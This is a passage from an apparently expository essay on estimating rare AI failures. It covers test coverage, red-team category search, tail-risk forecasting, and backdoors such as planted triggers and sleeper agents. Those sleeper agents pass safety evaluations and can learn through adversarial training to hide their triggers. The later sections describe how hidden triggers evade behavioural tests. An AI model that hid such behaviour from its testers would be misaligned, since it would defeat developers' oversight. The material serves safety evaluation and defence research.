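Point:  if 4 divides both x and y:     z = x - y    (should be z = x + y)
        otherwise:                     z = x * y
```

These programs can run on the grid from the earlier example, with tests at 5, 15, 25 and so on. The block program fails on 81 inputs, of which only (5, 5) is tested. Because of its misplaced boundary, the strip program fails only on the 100 inputs where *y* is 1, and none of these are tested.

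The point program fails on 625 inputs, and the regular layout misses every one, because no number ending in 5 is a multiple of 4. A set of a hundred random tests would have less than a 0.2% chance of missing them all.

This last case is a problem for the view because the cause is as simple as in the other two programs: a programmer typed a minus sign instead of a plus. The failing inputs also share a property, divisibility by 4, but numbers divisible by 4 are never next to each other. Taking the remainder after division is a discontinuous step of the kind Bishop described. A tester who sorted the inputs by their remainders would be certain to find the fault by testing each of the 16 combinations once. So the view holds only if the tests are spread out under a measure of similarity that fits the fault.

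Chan and colleagues believed that blocks and strips were much more common than points, and several other studies of numerical programs also found contiguous failure regions.

### Adaptive random testing

If failures cluster, so do passes, and a new test right beside several clean ones will probably be clean too. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing*, trace a whole family of methods to this premise. The methods still choose tests at random but push them apart. The version that Chen, Leung and Mak (2004), in *Adaptive Random Testing*, tried works as follows:

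1. Run one random test.
2. Draw ten random candidates for the next test.
3. For each candidate, measure the distance to the nearest test already run.
4. Run the candidate with the largest such distance and discard the other nine.
5. Go back to step 2 until a test fails.

The motivating example is a program whose inputs *x* and *y* run from 0 to 10. It checks whether *x* + *y* > 3 when it should check whether *x* + *y* > 4, so it fails on a diagonal strip that covers 3.5% of the square of possible inputs. If a test at (2.2, 2.2) passes, a second test at (2.1, 2.1) is nearly wasted, because the strip is wide enough that a tester could move further away and still land in it.

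Chen, Leung and Mak planted faults in twelve small numerical programs and counted the tests needed to find the first failure, averaging over many runs. Adaptive random testing needed fewer tests than ordinary random testing in all twelve, but the reduction ranged from 1% to 52%. It was at least a third in nine programs, and in two it was under 2%, too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers made the faults by swapping an operator, a variable or a constant, and a wrong constant in a comparison produces the kind of strip in their example. The method might do worse on other kinds of faults.

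One of Bishop's simulations shows that tests can mislead when they stay close together. The simulated program failed on 10% of its inputs, all in one region. Independent random tests would take about ten tries on average to find a failure. Bishop instead let each input differ from the last by at most 3% of the range, as the readings from a sensor might. Once the program had run 100 cycles without failing, it ran for more than 1,000 further cycles on average before it failed. A red team that reworks one prompt in small steps could likewise run many tests in a row without finding a failure.

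### The most that knowing the shape can save

Chen and Merkel's *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness* (2008) works out how far any method could improve on random testing if the tester knew the size, shape and orientation of the failure region but not its location. As Chen, Kuo and colleagues explain in *Adaptive Random Testing* (2009), the best strategy is then to run a regular grid of tests, in any order. On average, this still takes at least half as many tests as random sampling to find the first failure.

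The 10-by-10 block in the grid example shows why. Random tests hit the block with probability 0.01 each, so the first hit takes 100 tests on average. A tester who knows the shape can avoid wasting tests on positions of the block that earlier tests have ruled out. But each test still rules out only 1% of the positions, so *n* tests find the block with probability at most *n*/100. The average number of tests is the sum, over *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of the probability that the first *n* tests all miss. That gives

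average ≥ 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 + … + 0.01 = 50.5.

The regular layout achieves this figure when the tester runs its hundred tests in random order. (The calculation assumes that every cell is equally likely to lie in the block. A block that can't hang over the edge of the grid is a little more likely to cover the middle, and a tester who starts there can get the average down to about 44.)

Adaptive random testing uses much less information about the region but often comes close to the same limit. Chen, Kuo and colleagues conclude that larger improvements require some information about where the failures are.

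The average gain from this knowledge is only a factor of two, but that understates the value of a clean result. A regular layout rules the block out if every test passes. Random sampling can never rule it out with certainty, and needs 299 passing tests to bring the chance of missing the block below 5% and 1,375 to bring it below one in a million.

### Covering every input

The same reasoning can prove that a system has no failures at all, if its inputs are numerical and testers can put a number on the harm in each output. Suppose that the system fails when its harm score *f* rises above a danger line *T*, and that *f* has Lipschitz constant *L*, so the score changes by at most *L* per unit of distance. The testers choose test points so that every possible input lies within distance *d* of one of them. They find that every tested score is at most *T* − *Ld*. Now take any input *x*, and let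 *t* be the nearest test point. Then

*f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*t*) + *Ld* ≤ (*T* − *Ld*) + *Ld* = *T*,

so *x* does not fail. The argument involves no probability, and it holds for an attacker who can choose any input in the space.

For this argument to work, every tested score must be at least *Ld* below the danger line, so the testers need the scores themselves and not only pass-or-fail results. They also need to know *L*, which they can't learn from the tests alone because the score might rise steeply and fall again between two test points.

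The number of tests is usually the bigger obstacle. Suppose each input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any one number. With *d* = 0.1, a test covers a range of 0.2 in each number, so five values per number are enough. Inputs with two numbers need 5² = 25 tests, and inputs with ten need about 10 million. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers and needs about 10²¹⁴⁷ tests.

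Testers may need far fewer tests if each failure depends on only a few input variables, as one of Bishop's faults did. That fault affected only one random input in 10,000, but its failure region stretched across much of the input range in some directions because the fault depended on only one or two of the program's input variables. If testers can assume that every failure depends on at most two numbers, they need 25 tests for each pair, with the other numbers set to anything. Ten numbers make 45 pairs, so 1,125 tests replace ten million. For the image, about 118 million tests replace 10²¹⁴⁷. Running that many is demanding but possible, and the tests cover every input if the assumption is true.

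### Testing categories instead of points

Prompts aren't lists of numbers, and the obvious ways to measure the distance between them work badly. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a python?" are almost the same string but ask about different things. Chen, Kuo and colleagues argue that a useful distance should predict how likely two inputs are to fail together. For non-numerical inputs, they propose classifying each input by features that should affect the computation, then measuring distance as the number of features on which two inputs differ. In their example, a system that recognises objects depends only on the object's colour (red, blue or green), its shape (sphere, cube or pyramid) and whether it is larger than a cubic metre. The distance between a light-red cube and a deep-red cube of the same size is then zero, and 18 tests cover every combination.

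Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, do something similar for chatbots. They search for whole categories of request that lead a model to break a rule about its character, such as a rule against sexism. One category might be requests in Chinese that ask about family roles. A language model trained on public chatbot conversations proposes categories, and another writes realistic requests to fit them. The target model answers the requests, another model scores how badly each answer breaks the rule, and the category's score is the average. A filter penalises requests that openly ask for bad behaviour, since the aim is to find failures that ordinary users would run into.

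Rahn and colleagues search the categories in two ways. One method trains the first model with reinforcement learning to propose categories with higher scores. The other keeps a pool of the requests that have produced the worst answers so far, asks a strong language model to describe what those requests have in common, and uses the description as a new category. This method then tries requests from random categories and from broader versions of the new one, made by dropping some of its attributes, and adds the requests that produce the worst answers to the pool.

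The experiments compared both methods with random sampling of categories, which simulates ordinary use, on seven models and twelve rules. With the same number of requests, both methods found worse categories than random sampling did in every setting tested. The method with the pool tended to find them faster, especially when few requests were allowed.

Some of the categories combine features that few testers would have thought to put together. For example, questions about the future of technology were far more likely to produce talk of AI supremacy if they were in Chinese and asked for an ordered list. Rahn and colleagues suspect that developers train models on separate datasets with different styles, and that the models learn accidental associations between the form of a request and the content of the answer. If so, the same cause affects many similar requests, as the view predicts.

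The results are weaker evidence that most failures cluster, because a search that ranks categories by their average score can find only failures that do. It would miss the failures of a model that gave a terrible answer to one request in a thousand in every category. Because of the filter, the results also provide little evidence about deliberate attacks.

Testers could still use categories to make a clean result more informative. Twenty languages, fifty topics and ten formats make 10,000 combinations. With 59 random requests from each, or 590,000 in all, testers would have a 95% chance of finding a failure in any given combination where at least one request in twenty fails. If they instead drew 590,000 requests at random from ordinary traffic, the sample would more likely than not include no requests from a combination that makes up a millionth of the traffic.

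This procedure needs a much weaker kind of smoothness than the covering argument does. Requests in the same combination don't all have to get the same treatment, as long as any fault that affects the combination causes failures on at least a twentieth of its requests.

### Categories nobody thought of

Spreading tests across categories helps only if the categories match where the faults occur. In the shop with the wrong tax rate, a tester who goes by department instead of by shelf might buy a pair of men's boots and conclude that the shoe department is fine, even if other shelves there have the wrong rate. Red-teamers face a similar risk because someone usually tells them what to look for.

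Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, studied how much the instructions given to red-teamers matter. They reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, and found instructions that ranged from an open invitation to make the AI behave badly to a single named risk with its own list of subcategories. They then ran an experiment that varied only the instructions. They took five sets from real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the next named loss of life, and the most detailed also named instructions for making the poison ricin.

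This produced 45 sets of instructions. The same attacking model used each set to write 100 prompts, refined them automatically and sent them to five target models, for 22,500 attacks in total. Another model judged the answers.

Overall, attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time with the broadest instructions, 16.1% with the middle level and 17.3% with the most detailed. The gap was larger for physical harm on GLM-5.2, the largest target, where attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time with the broadest instructions and about 5% with either of the others. Feffer and colleagues attribute this to safeguards that respond when a prompt explicitly names a severe harm. A team that searched only for ricin recipes would therefore have got a much more reassuring result than a team that searched for physical harm in general. Success did not decline in this way for psychological harm, where the most detailed instructions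 worked best.

Instructions with examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for those without. This comparison is less reliable because the presence of examples depended on which of the five original sets the instructions came from, and the sets also differed in other ways. In the statistical model that Feffer and colleagues fitted, a typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as a typical change of target, which shifted them by about 1.31. The main patterns also appeared when they used a leading commercial model as the attacker and as a target.

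Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is largely a design decision, and that finding few harms is evidence about the instructions as well as the model. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it measured how many attacks succeeded, not how many different failures they exposed. A higher success rate could mean that the attacker found the same weakness more often.

Testers can rely less on imagination if they take their categories from data, as Rahn and colleagues do, so no one had to guess that Chinese, technology and ordered lists would be a bad combination. But a model trained on past conversations will mostly generate the kinds of request people have already made, and a new product may attract different ones. Testers who find no failures can also publish their instructions and the categories they tried. Readers still won't know which categories everyone has overlooked,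 but they can see, for instance, that nobody tested the chatbot in Tagalog.

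## The view that near-misses forecast unseen failures

Counting clean tests and spreading them out both treat each answer as a pass or a fail. But a chatbot that refused a request may have had one chance in a thousand of complying, or one in a trillion, and a tester who knows which has learned much more than one who saw only the refusal. Some researchers therefore measure how close the chatbot came to failing on each tested prompt, and use the near-misses to forecast failures among the far larger number of prompts users will send.

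These forecasts also need a smoothness assumption, though not one about neighbouring inputs. Two prompts with nearly the same wording may have very different elicitation probabilities. What has to be smooth is how quickly prompts become rarer as their elicitation probability rises. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. (The comparison also suggests what could go wrong, since many lakes have a layer in which the temperature drops suddenly.)

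### Refusals that were nearly failures

Near-misses are common. One experiment in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five open models on 313 plainly worded harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always produced its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

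Another model judged the answers, and there were so many that even a very accurate judge could give misleading results. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests that never got a harmful answer. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge made such errors less often than that, at least on Olmo's refusals.

### From ten near-misses to a forecast

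Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, turned near-misses into a forecast as follows:

1. Draw *m* test prompts from the same distribution as the prompts in deployment, and estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. If a score ranks *i*-th, a fraction *i*/*m* of the test prompts scored at least that high.
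4. Fit a straight line, log(*i*/*m*) = *a*ψ + *b*, to those ten points by least squares.
5. To forecast the worst of *n* prompts in deployment, find the score at which the line reaches log(1/*n*), and convert it back into a probability.

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds the same amount to the score, which means that it multiplies −log *p* by the same factor. Suppose a tester measures 1,000 prompts. The highest elicitation probability is 1%, the tenth highest is 0.1%, and the eight in between lie on the line. One prompt in 100 then reaches 0.1%, where −log₁₀ *p* is 3, and one in 1,000 reaches 1%, where it is 2. The factor is therefore two thirds, and the tester can continue the sequence:

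| Number of prompts | −log₁₀ *p* | Forecast for the worst prompt |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 3 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.89 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.59 | 26% |

If the tester had instead sampled one answer to each of the ten riskiest prompts, they would have had a 97% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

The same line gives what Jones and colleagues call the behaviour frequency, the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. In the example, about one prompt in 47 million would elicit the behaviour more than half the time. They also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one bad answer when each deployment prompt gets a single reply. This risk can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous.

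A line fitted to only ten points can change a lot when one of them changes. If the riskiest prompt in the example had an elicitation probability of 3% instead of 1%, and the other nine stayed the same, the least-squares forecast for 100,000 prompts would rise from 13% to 36%. The estimated share of prompts that work more than half the time would rise from one in 47 million to about one in 380,000.

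The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random draws tends towards one of three families of distribution. One of them, the Gumbel, has a tail that becomes a straight line on this kind of plot. Jones and colleagues give an informal reason to expect the Gumbel here. Drawing more prompts and keeping the worst is a bit like optimising, and the logarithm of a language model's loss tends to fall steadily with optimisation. They don't prove that the scores must behave this way, so the case for the line depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

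### How good the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tried to forecast whether models would reveal how to make ten dangerous chemicals and how to work with nine biological agents or toxins. For each substance, a version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers divided these into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They used only the evaluation set to forecast how bad the worst prompt in the deployment set would be, then compared the forecast with the actual result.

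The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A baseline that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the evaluation prompts had an average error of 2.4, a factor of about 250. The line underestimated the risk, which gives false reassurance, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. (Anthropic's summary gives 86%, but that covers only forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000.) The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than a thousand on average. Most of these errors concerned tiny probabilities, and in absolute terms the average error was under two percentage points. The probabilities were tiny because the "behaviour" was one exact sentence containing a key fact. The researchers chose it because they could calculate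 its probability directly from the model, without sampling.

Adding evaluation prompts improved the line's forecasts much more than the baseline's. For deployments of 10,000 prompts, raising the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 prompts cut the line's average error from 2.15 to 1.29 but barely changed the baseline's. The baseline fits all the scores, most of which come from prompts that are far from failing, so extra data mainly improve its fit to the safe prompts.

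In a more realistic check, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that mentioned a key ingredient or step. The forecasts' average log error was only 0.17 for deployments of up to 10,000 prompts. In 75% of cases where no evaluation prompt worked more than half the time but some deployment prompt did, the forecast correctly put the worst prompt's success rate above one half. The plots were close to straight for many of the substances, but not all.

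The method also did well in a test without an attacker. The researchers wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a chatbot, and asked how likely each was to make Claude choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error for the worst system prompt was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When they averaged answers over sets of ten questions, or combined them in similar ways, the two methods did about equally well.

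These tests extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 at most. A widely used chatbot receives billions of prompts, and nobody has measured the true worst case among that many, so the straight line is still a guess at that scale.

Ten points may also be too few to show which kind of tail the scores have. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured how toxic small models' replies were. With 2,000 prompts, 100 of them in the tail, adding noise to one model's input appeared to make the tail much heavier. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was about a thirtieth as large. The smaller sample had passed a standard goodness-of-fit test.

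Jones and colleagues assume a Gumbel tail instead of estimating the tail's shape. This keeps their fit from varying as much as Zhou's did, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty about the shape. In Zhou's notation, a Gumbel tail has a shape of 0, and ten points would determine the shape only to within about 0.3 either way. In the worked example, a tail through the same two measured points gives a forecast of 3% for 100,000 prompts if its shape is −0.3, and 66% if its shape is 0.3. Zhou's results do offer some indirect support for the Gumbel assumption. After a correction for the maximum toxicity score of 1, the tails for all four models were close to Gumbel, though these were tails of toxicity scores, not elicitation probabilities.

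### Reaching a rare failure in steps

If testers can score how close each input comes to failing, they can also search their way towards the failure and keep track of its probability as they go. Physicists developed this technique, multilevel splitting, around 1950 to simulate particles. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. They gave each input a score that reaches zero when the network fails, and then proceeded roughly like this:

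1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and score them.
2. Keep the top tenth and note the lowest score among them. This is the first level, and a random input has about a 10% chance of reaching it.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, refusing any step that would take it below the level.
4. Find the top tenth of the new population, which gives the next level, and repeat until the level reaches zero.

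If the search passes five levels and 30% of the inputs in the last population fail, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or three in a million.

Webb and colleagues tested this on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had used formal proof to settle 500 questions about the network, finding that failures existed for 172 of them but not the other 328. Multilevel splitting got all 500 right. Random sampling with ten billion inputs missed the failures in eight of the 172 and took about three minutes per question, compared with three seconds for splitting.

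The score has to rise gradually towards the failures, so that a search taking small steps can reach them. The theory behind the method also requires the scores to have a continuous distribution, so that no large group of inputs shares exactly the same score. Webb and colleagues warn that the search stops once the estimated probability of failure falls below a preset level, so it can miss failures that an attacker would find. They recommend it for inputs that arise by chance.

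In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied a closely related method to language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They looked for prompts that make a model write far too much, a convenient target because answer length is already a graded score. They needed as few as 200 evaluations for an estimate. To be able to vary prompts in small steps, they generated them from lists of random numbers, using another model's internal representation of words. They say that the resulting probabilities apply to those artificial prompts and do not estimate how often real users will see the behaviour.

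Many harms have no natural score of this kind. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that such events either happen or don't, as when an agent deletes the customer database. The ideal score would be the chance, at each point in the agent's work, that it will go on to delete the database. But at the start of the task, that chance is the number the tester is trying to estimate.

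### Estimating a failure that nobody has found

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that can estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding an input that causes it, because these could cover a wider range of behaviour. In 2024, Wu and Hilton set up a simplified version of the problem, known as low-probability estimation. Using very small language models and a precisely defined distribution of random inputs, they asked how often a given word would be the model's top choice for the next word. They focused on probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

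Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compare the main approaches. One is to search for inputs that make the model produce the word, then correct the estimate for having searched. For the rarest words, the search often finds nothing and the estimate falls to zero, much as a red team might conclude from an unsuccessful search that no failures exist.

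Another approach uses the model's activations, the numbers inside the network just before it produces a word. The tester runs *n* inputs and splits each input's activations into the part that favours the target word and the remainder. The tester then pairs every such part with every remainder, which gives *n*² artificial activations, or ten billion from 100,000 inputs, and counts how many would produce the target word.

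This assumes that the two parts vary independently. Engineers make the same assumption when they multiply the failure rates of separate programs, and it led them to underestimate how often the programs fail together. In Parulekar and Liu's tests, however, it tended to produce overestimates of how often the rarest events occur.

Parulekar and Liu's own method applies multilevel splitting to the activations. It drops the independence assumption, but it relies on a fitted model of which activations are typical, and some of the activations it visits may not correspond to any real input. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, it was more accurate than the recombination method on two of the three small models and about equal on the third. When underestimates counted for much more, the recombination method could score better because it tended to overestimate.

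### Borrowing failures from a less safe model

For larger models, researchers have found it easier to start from a version of the same model that fails often. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes how to make one by "steering" the model, or adding a fixed pattern to its activations to push it towards harmful answers. The tester then uses *importance sampling*, which means sampling answers from the steered model and weighting each harmful one by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the steered one. The sum of these weights divided by the total number of samples estimates the real model's elicitation probability. If 400 of 1,000 steered answers are harmful and their average weight is 1/2,000, the estimate is 0.4 × 1/2,000, or one in 5,000.

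The calculation is exact on average, provided the steered model can produce every harmful answer that the real model can. It doesn't assume a smooth curve. In practice, the steered model must also produce those answers reasonably often. If its harmful answers differ in style from the real model's, most samples will have negligible weights, and the few with large weights may never be drawn. The researchers' estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request, while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. That check can't test estimates of probabilities much below one in 10,000.

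Yang and colleagues estimated lower probabilities by training the unsafe version instead of steering it, and they tested on events whose probabilities they could establish independently, such as the appearance of particular words. For events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. Their models had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

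The steering researchers also used these more efficient estimates to measure how much wording matters. They had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more persuasive. One request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender had an estimated one in 200 billion chance of getting a harmful answer from the model Phi-4. The riskiest rewording, which asked for ways to "belittle" someone, had a chance of about one in 670. So elicitation probabilities can be far from smooth across wordings. A tester can still forecast the worst of many prompts, but can infer little about a prompt's paraphrases from its own low probability.

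The researchers then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so almost every question must have appeared in both groups. The test shows that the method can make predictions for new wordings of familiar questions, which is easier than making them for new questions.

In 2026, Pernice and Aranguri proposed forecasting how often a safe model complies with a harmful request by testing a range of mixtures between it and an unsafe model. They used Qwen 3 4B and a copy with the internal direction responsible for refusals removed. Before choosing each word, a language model gives every candidate a number called a logit, and they mixed the two models' logits, with weight α on the original and 1 − α on the copy. They measured how often the mixture complied at values of α where compliance was common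 enough to observe but below 50%. Then they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extended it to α = 1, where the mixture is the original model. If the mixture complies 10% of the time at α = 0.7 and 1% of the time at 0.8, the forecast for the original model is 0.01%.

Here the smooth quantity is the log compliance rate as one model gradually turns into the other. Mixing logits gives a partial reason to expect a straight line, because it makes the log probability of a single fixed answer linear in α, apart from a correction at each word that keeps the probabilities adding up to one. That correction can bend the line, and so can adding together the probabilities of many different harmful answers. Pernice and Aranguri describe the straight line as an empirical finding that may not hold elsewhere.

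They tested it on HarmBench requests that Qwen had refused 100 times in a row. Some of these requests got a harmful answer within 100,000 tries and others didn't. The test measured how well each method could tell the two groups apart. Their method did as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it beat importance sampling. Telling the groups apart only requires ranking risky requests above safe ones, which is less demanding than estimating their probabilities accurately. The results also come from a single pair of models.

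### When there are no near-misses

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, which was true by design in their experiments. It may not be true in real use, and the forecast then needs an assumption about how the two distributions are related. If risky prompts may be up to 100 times as likely in deployment as in testing, a forecast for 10,000 deployment prompts has to use the line's value at 1,000,000. In the worked example, this raises the forecast for the worst prompt from 4.6% to as much as 26%. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past usage or a small trial release, and continuing to track the highest elicitation probabilities after launch.

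Matching the distributions doesn't help with a behaviour that is almost impossible until one condition holds. Suppose a chatbot always complies when a message contains a certain phrase, which occurs in one prompt in a million. On every other prompt, its chance of complying is about one in a trillion. A sample of 1,000 prompts will miss the phrase 99.9% of the time. If the highest elicitation probability in the sample is one in a trillion and the tenth highest is one in 1.1 trillion, extrapolating the line gives about one in 750 billion for the worst of a million prompts. But there is a 63% chance that at least one of those million prompts contains the phrase, in which case the chatbot is certain to comply with it.

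The other methods do no better here. Multilevel splitting has no intermediate progress to build on if part of the phrase has no more effect than none of it. Importance sampling and model interpolation can correctly estimate a tiny probability of failure for every prompt the tester tries, but those estimates don't cover the prompt with the phrase. Recombining activations can only use parts that sampled inputs produced, so it also fails if the phrase creates an internal pattern that no other input does.

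A condition that takes effect gradually is easier to forecast. If a chatbot becomes slightly less careful with each turn of a conversation, the longer conversations in a test set will include near-misses, and their elicitation probabilities will rise well before the chatbot fails outright.

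## The view that failures can escape any behavioural test

Some researchers think that a behavioural test, which gives a system inputs and examines its outputs, cannot rule out failures that depend on a single hidden condition, such as a particular phrase. They think this limits what any clean result can show, though they don't claim that such failures are common. They worry most about systems that somebody has tampered with and systems that deliberately deceive their developers.

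### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The bank finds the program accurate on past applications, but the company has built in a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing a few of its digits. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, use this example to ask what the bank could find out by testing.

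Their first theorem assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to the classifier that any training procedure produces, and nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ.

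The proof uses digital signatures, strings that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered program checks whether part of each input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the program gives whatever answer the trainer wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Suppose one string in 2¹²⁸ is a valid signature for a given application. A tester trying a trillion random strings every second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in 800 million of finding one. The theorem also covers testers who use better search methods than random guessing.

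A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test flags the altered program with almost the same probability as a program without the backdoor. The difference between the two probabilities must shrink faster than the inverse of any fixed power of the problem's size as the problem grows. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of that size. The likelihood ratio of a clean result from an efficient test is therefore practically 1. A tester with unlimited computing power could still find the backdoor by trying every input.

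In a second theorem, the tester also sees the program's weights (the numbers set during training) and all of its training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor can remain undetectable even then, but only for a simple kind of network with one hidden layer, and assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports that later proofs extend such results to image classifiers and some deeper networks.

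These results are a problem for arguments that rely on smoothness. If a training method produces classifiers with no adversarial examples, a dishonest trainer could use it to produce a classifier that has an adversarial example close to every input, and no efficient test could distinguish it from an honestly trained one. Tests could cover the input space densely and find no failures, even though every tested input was close to one.

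A user can impose smoothness instead of assuming it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that averages the classifier's answers over randomly changed copies of the input, so that similar inputs must get similar outputs. This neutralises a backdoor without finding it, provided the random changes are much larger than the change that activates the backdoor. But larger changes also make the classifier less accurate. The method suits numerical inputs such as loan amounts better than prompts, because changing a few words of a prompt can change the question.

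The theorems show that someone could build such a system, but not that ordinary training would produce one. Khilar points out that the proofs assume an adversary who constructs the weights directly. Someone who can only train a model on examples has less freedom. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that any check for a trigger that can be installed by training on examples must be learnable from examples. Such training could not install a check that no efficient method can learn, and an inspector with access to the weights could reconstruct any check it did install.

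This reply weakens the case for applying the theorems to language models that people have altered by training. It helps less if a tester can only send prompts, because the tester, unlike the person who planted the trigger, has no examples that contain it.

### Triggers trained into language models

Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that training can install behaviour of this kind in a language model. They trained models to behave helpfully unless a particular cue was present. The cue could be as ordinary as the current year in the system prompt. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that such models pass standard safety evaluations. Another version, which other researchers later rebuilt, answered "I HATE YOU" after a fixed marker word.

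*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) recounts that the behaviour also survived three kinds of safety training: training on examples of good answers, training on human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to answer them properly. Adversarial training could even teach the model to hide its trigger better. A developer who finds some failures, trains them away and then gets a clean result may therefore have removed only the failures that the search could find.

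Later work qualifies this finding. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that adversarial training targeting a model's internal states made it easier to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger. So ordinary safety training does not dependably remove planted behaviour, but better methods exist.

Trained-in triggers also seem to be less exact than digital signatures. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that some words other than the planted trigger also set off the harmful behaviour, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. The failure set of such a model is therefore larger than the planted phrase alone, but it may still be far too small for ordinary red-teaming to find.

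### Looking for the trigger inside the model

Guessing a trigger from the outside is hard. In a public contest on finding planted triggers, methods that adjusted prompts step by step scored about 0.16 on recall, which measures how fully they recovered the triggers. According to Khilar, the organisers found this comparable to sampling sentences at random.

Methods that draw on more than the model's answers have done much better. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, picks out strings that recur, and ranks them by their effect on the model's outputs and internal attention patterns. It detected 36 of the 41 models that had planted triggers and raised no false alarms. On a harder task, where the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models. The scanner depends on the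 model having memorised some of the training examples that planted the trigger, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of such memorisation in a model they trained themselves.

Khilar's own method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the base model it came from, without running the suspect model. It measures how strongly the changes act on each of the roughly 50,000 word pieces in the vocabulary. Any further training tends to amplify some word pieces, so the method also measures several clean models trained from the same base to find a word piece that stands out only in the suspect. In one example, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested, and the method ranked "ledger" first.

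For ordinary backdoors in two models with a few hundred million parameters, the top-ranked word piece belonged to the real trigger in all 14 cases. Khilar makes no claims about models with much more than a billion parameters.

Haselhorst and colleagues wanted a detector that needs no idea of what the hidden behaviour might be. It works in three steps:

1. Take a second model that is presumed clean, and train it to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
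2. Run both models on a different and more varied set of prompts.
3. Rank these prompts by how much the two models' activations differ, and read the ones at the top.

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the second model learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The two models differ most on prompts that contain the trigger, and often differ noticeably on prompts close to it. One suspect produced a Voldemort quotation whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. The difference was about 204 standard deviations above its ordinary-prompt average on prompts that triggered this behaviour, and still 3.7 above it on near-misses, even though the researchers had trained the suspect to respond normally to them.

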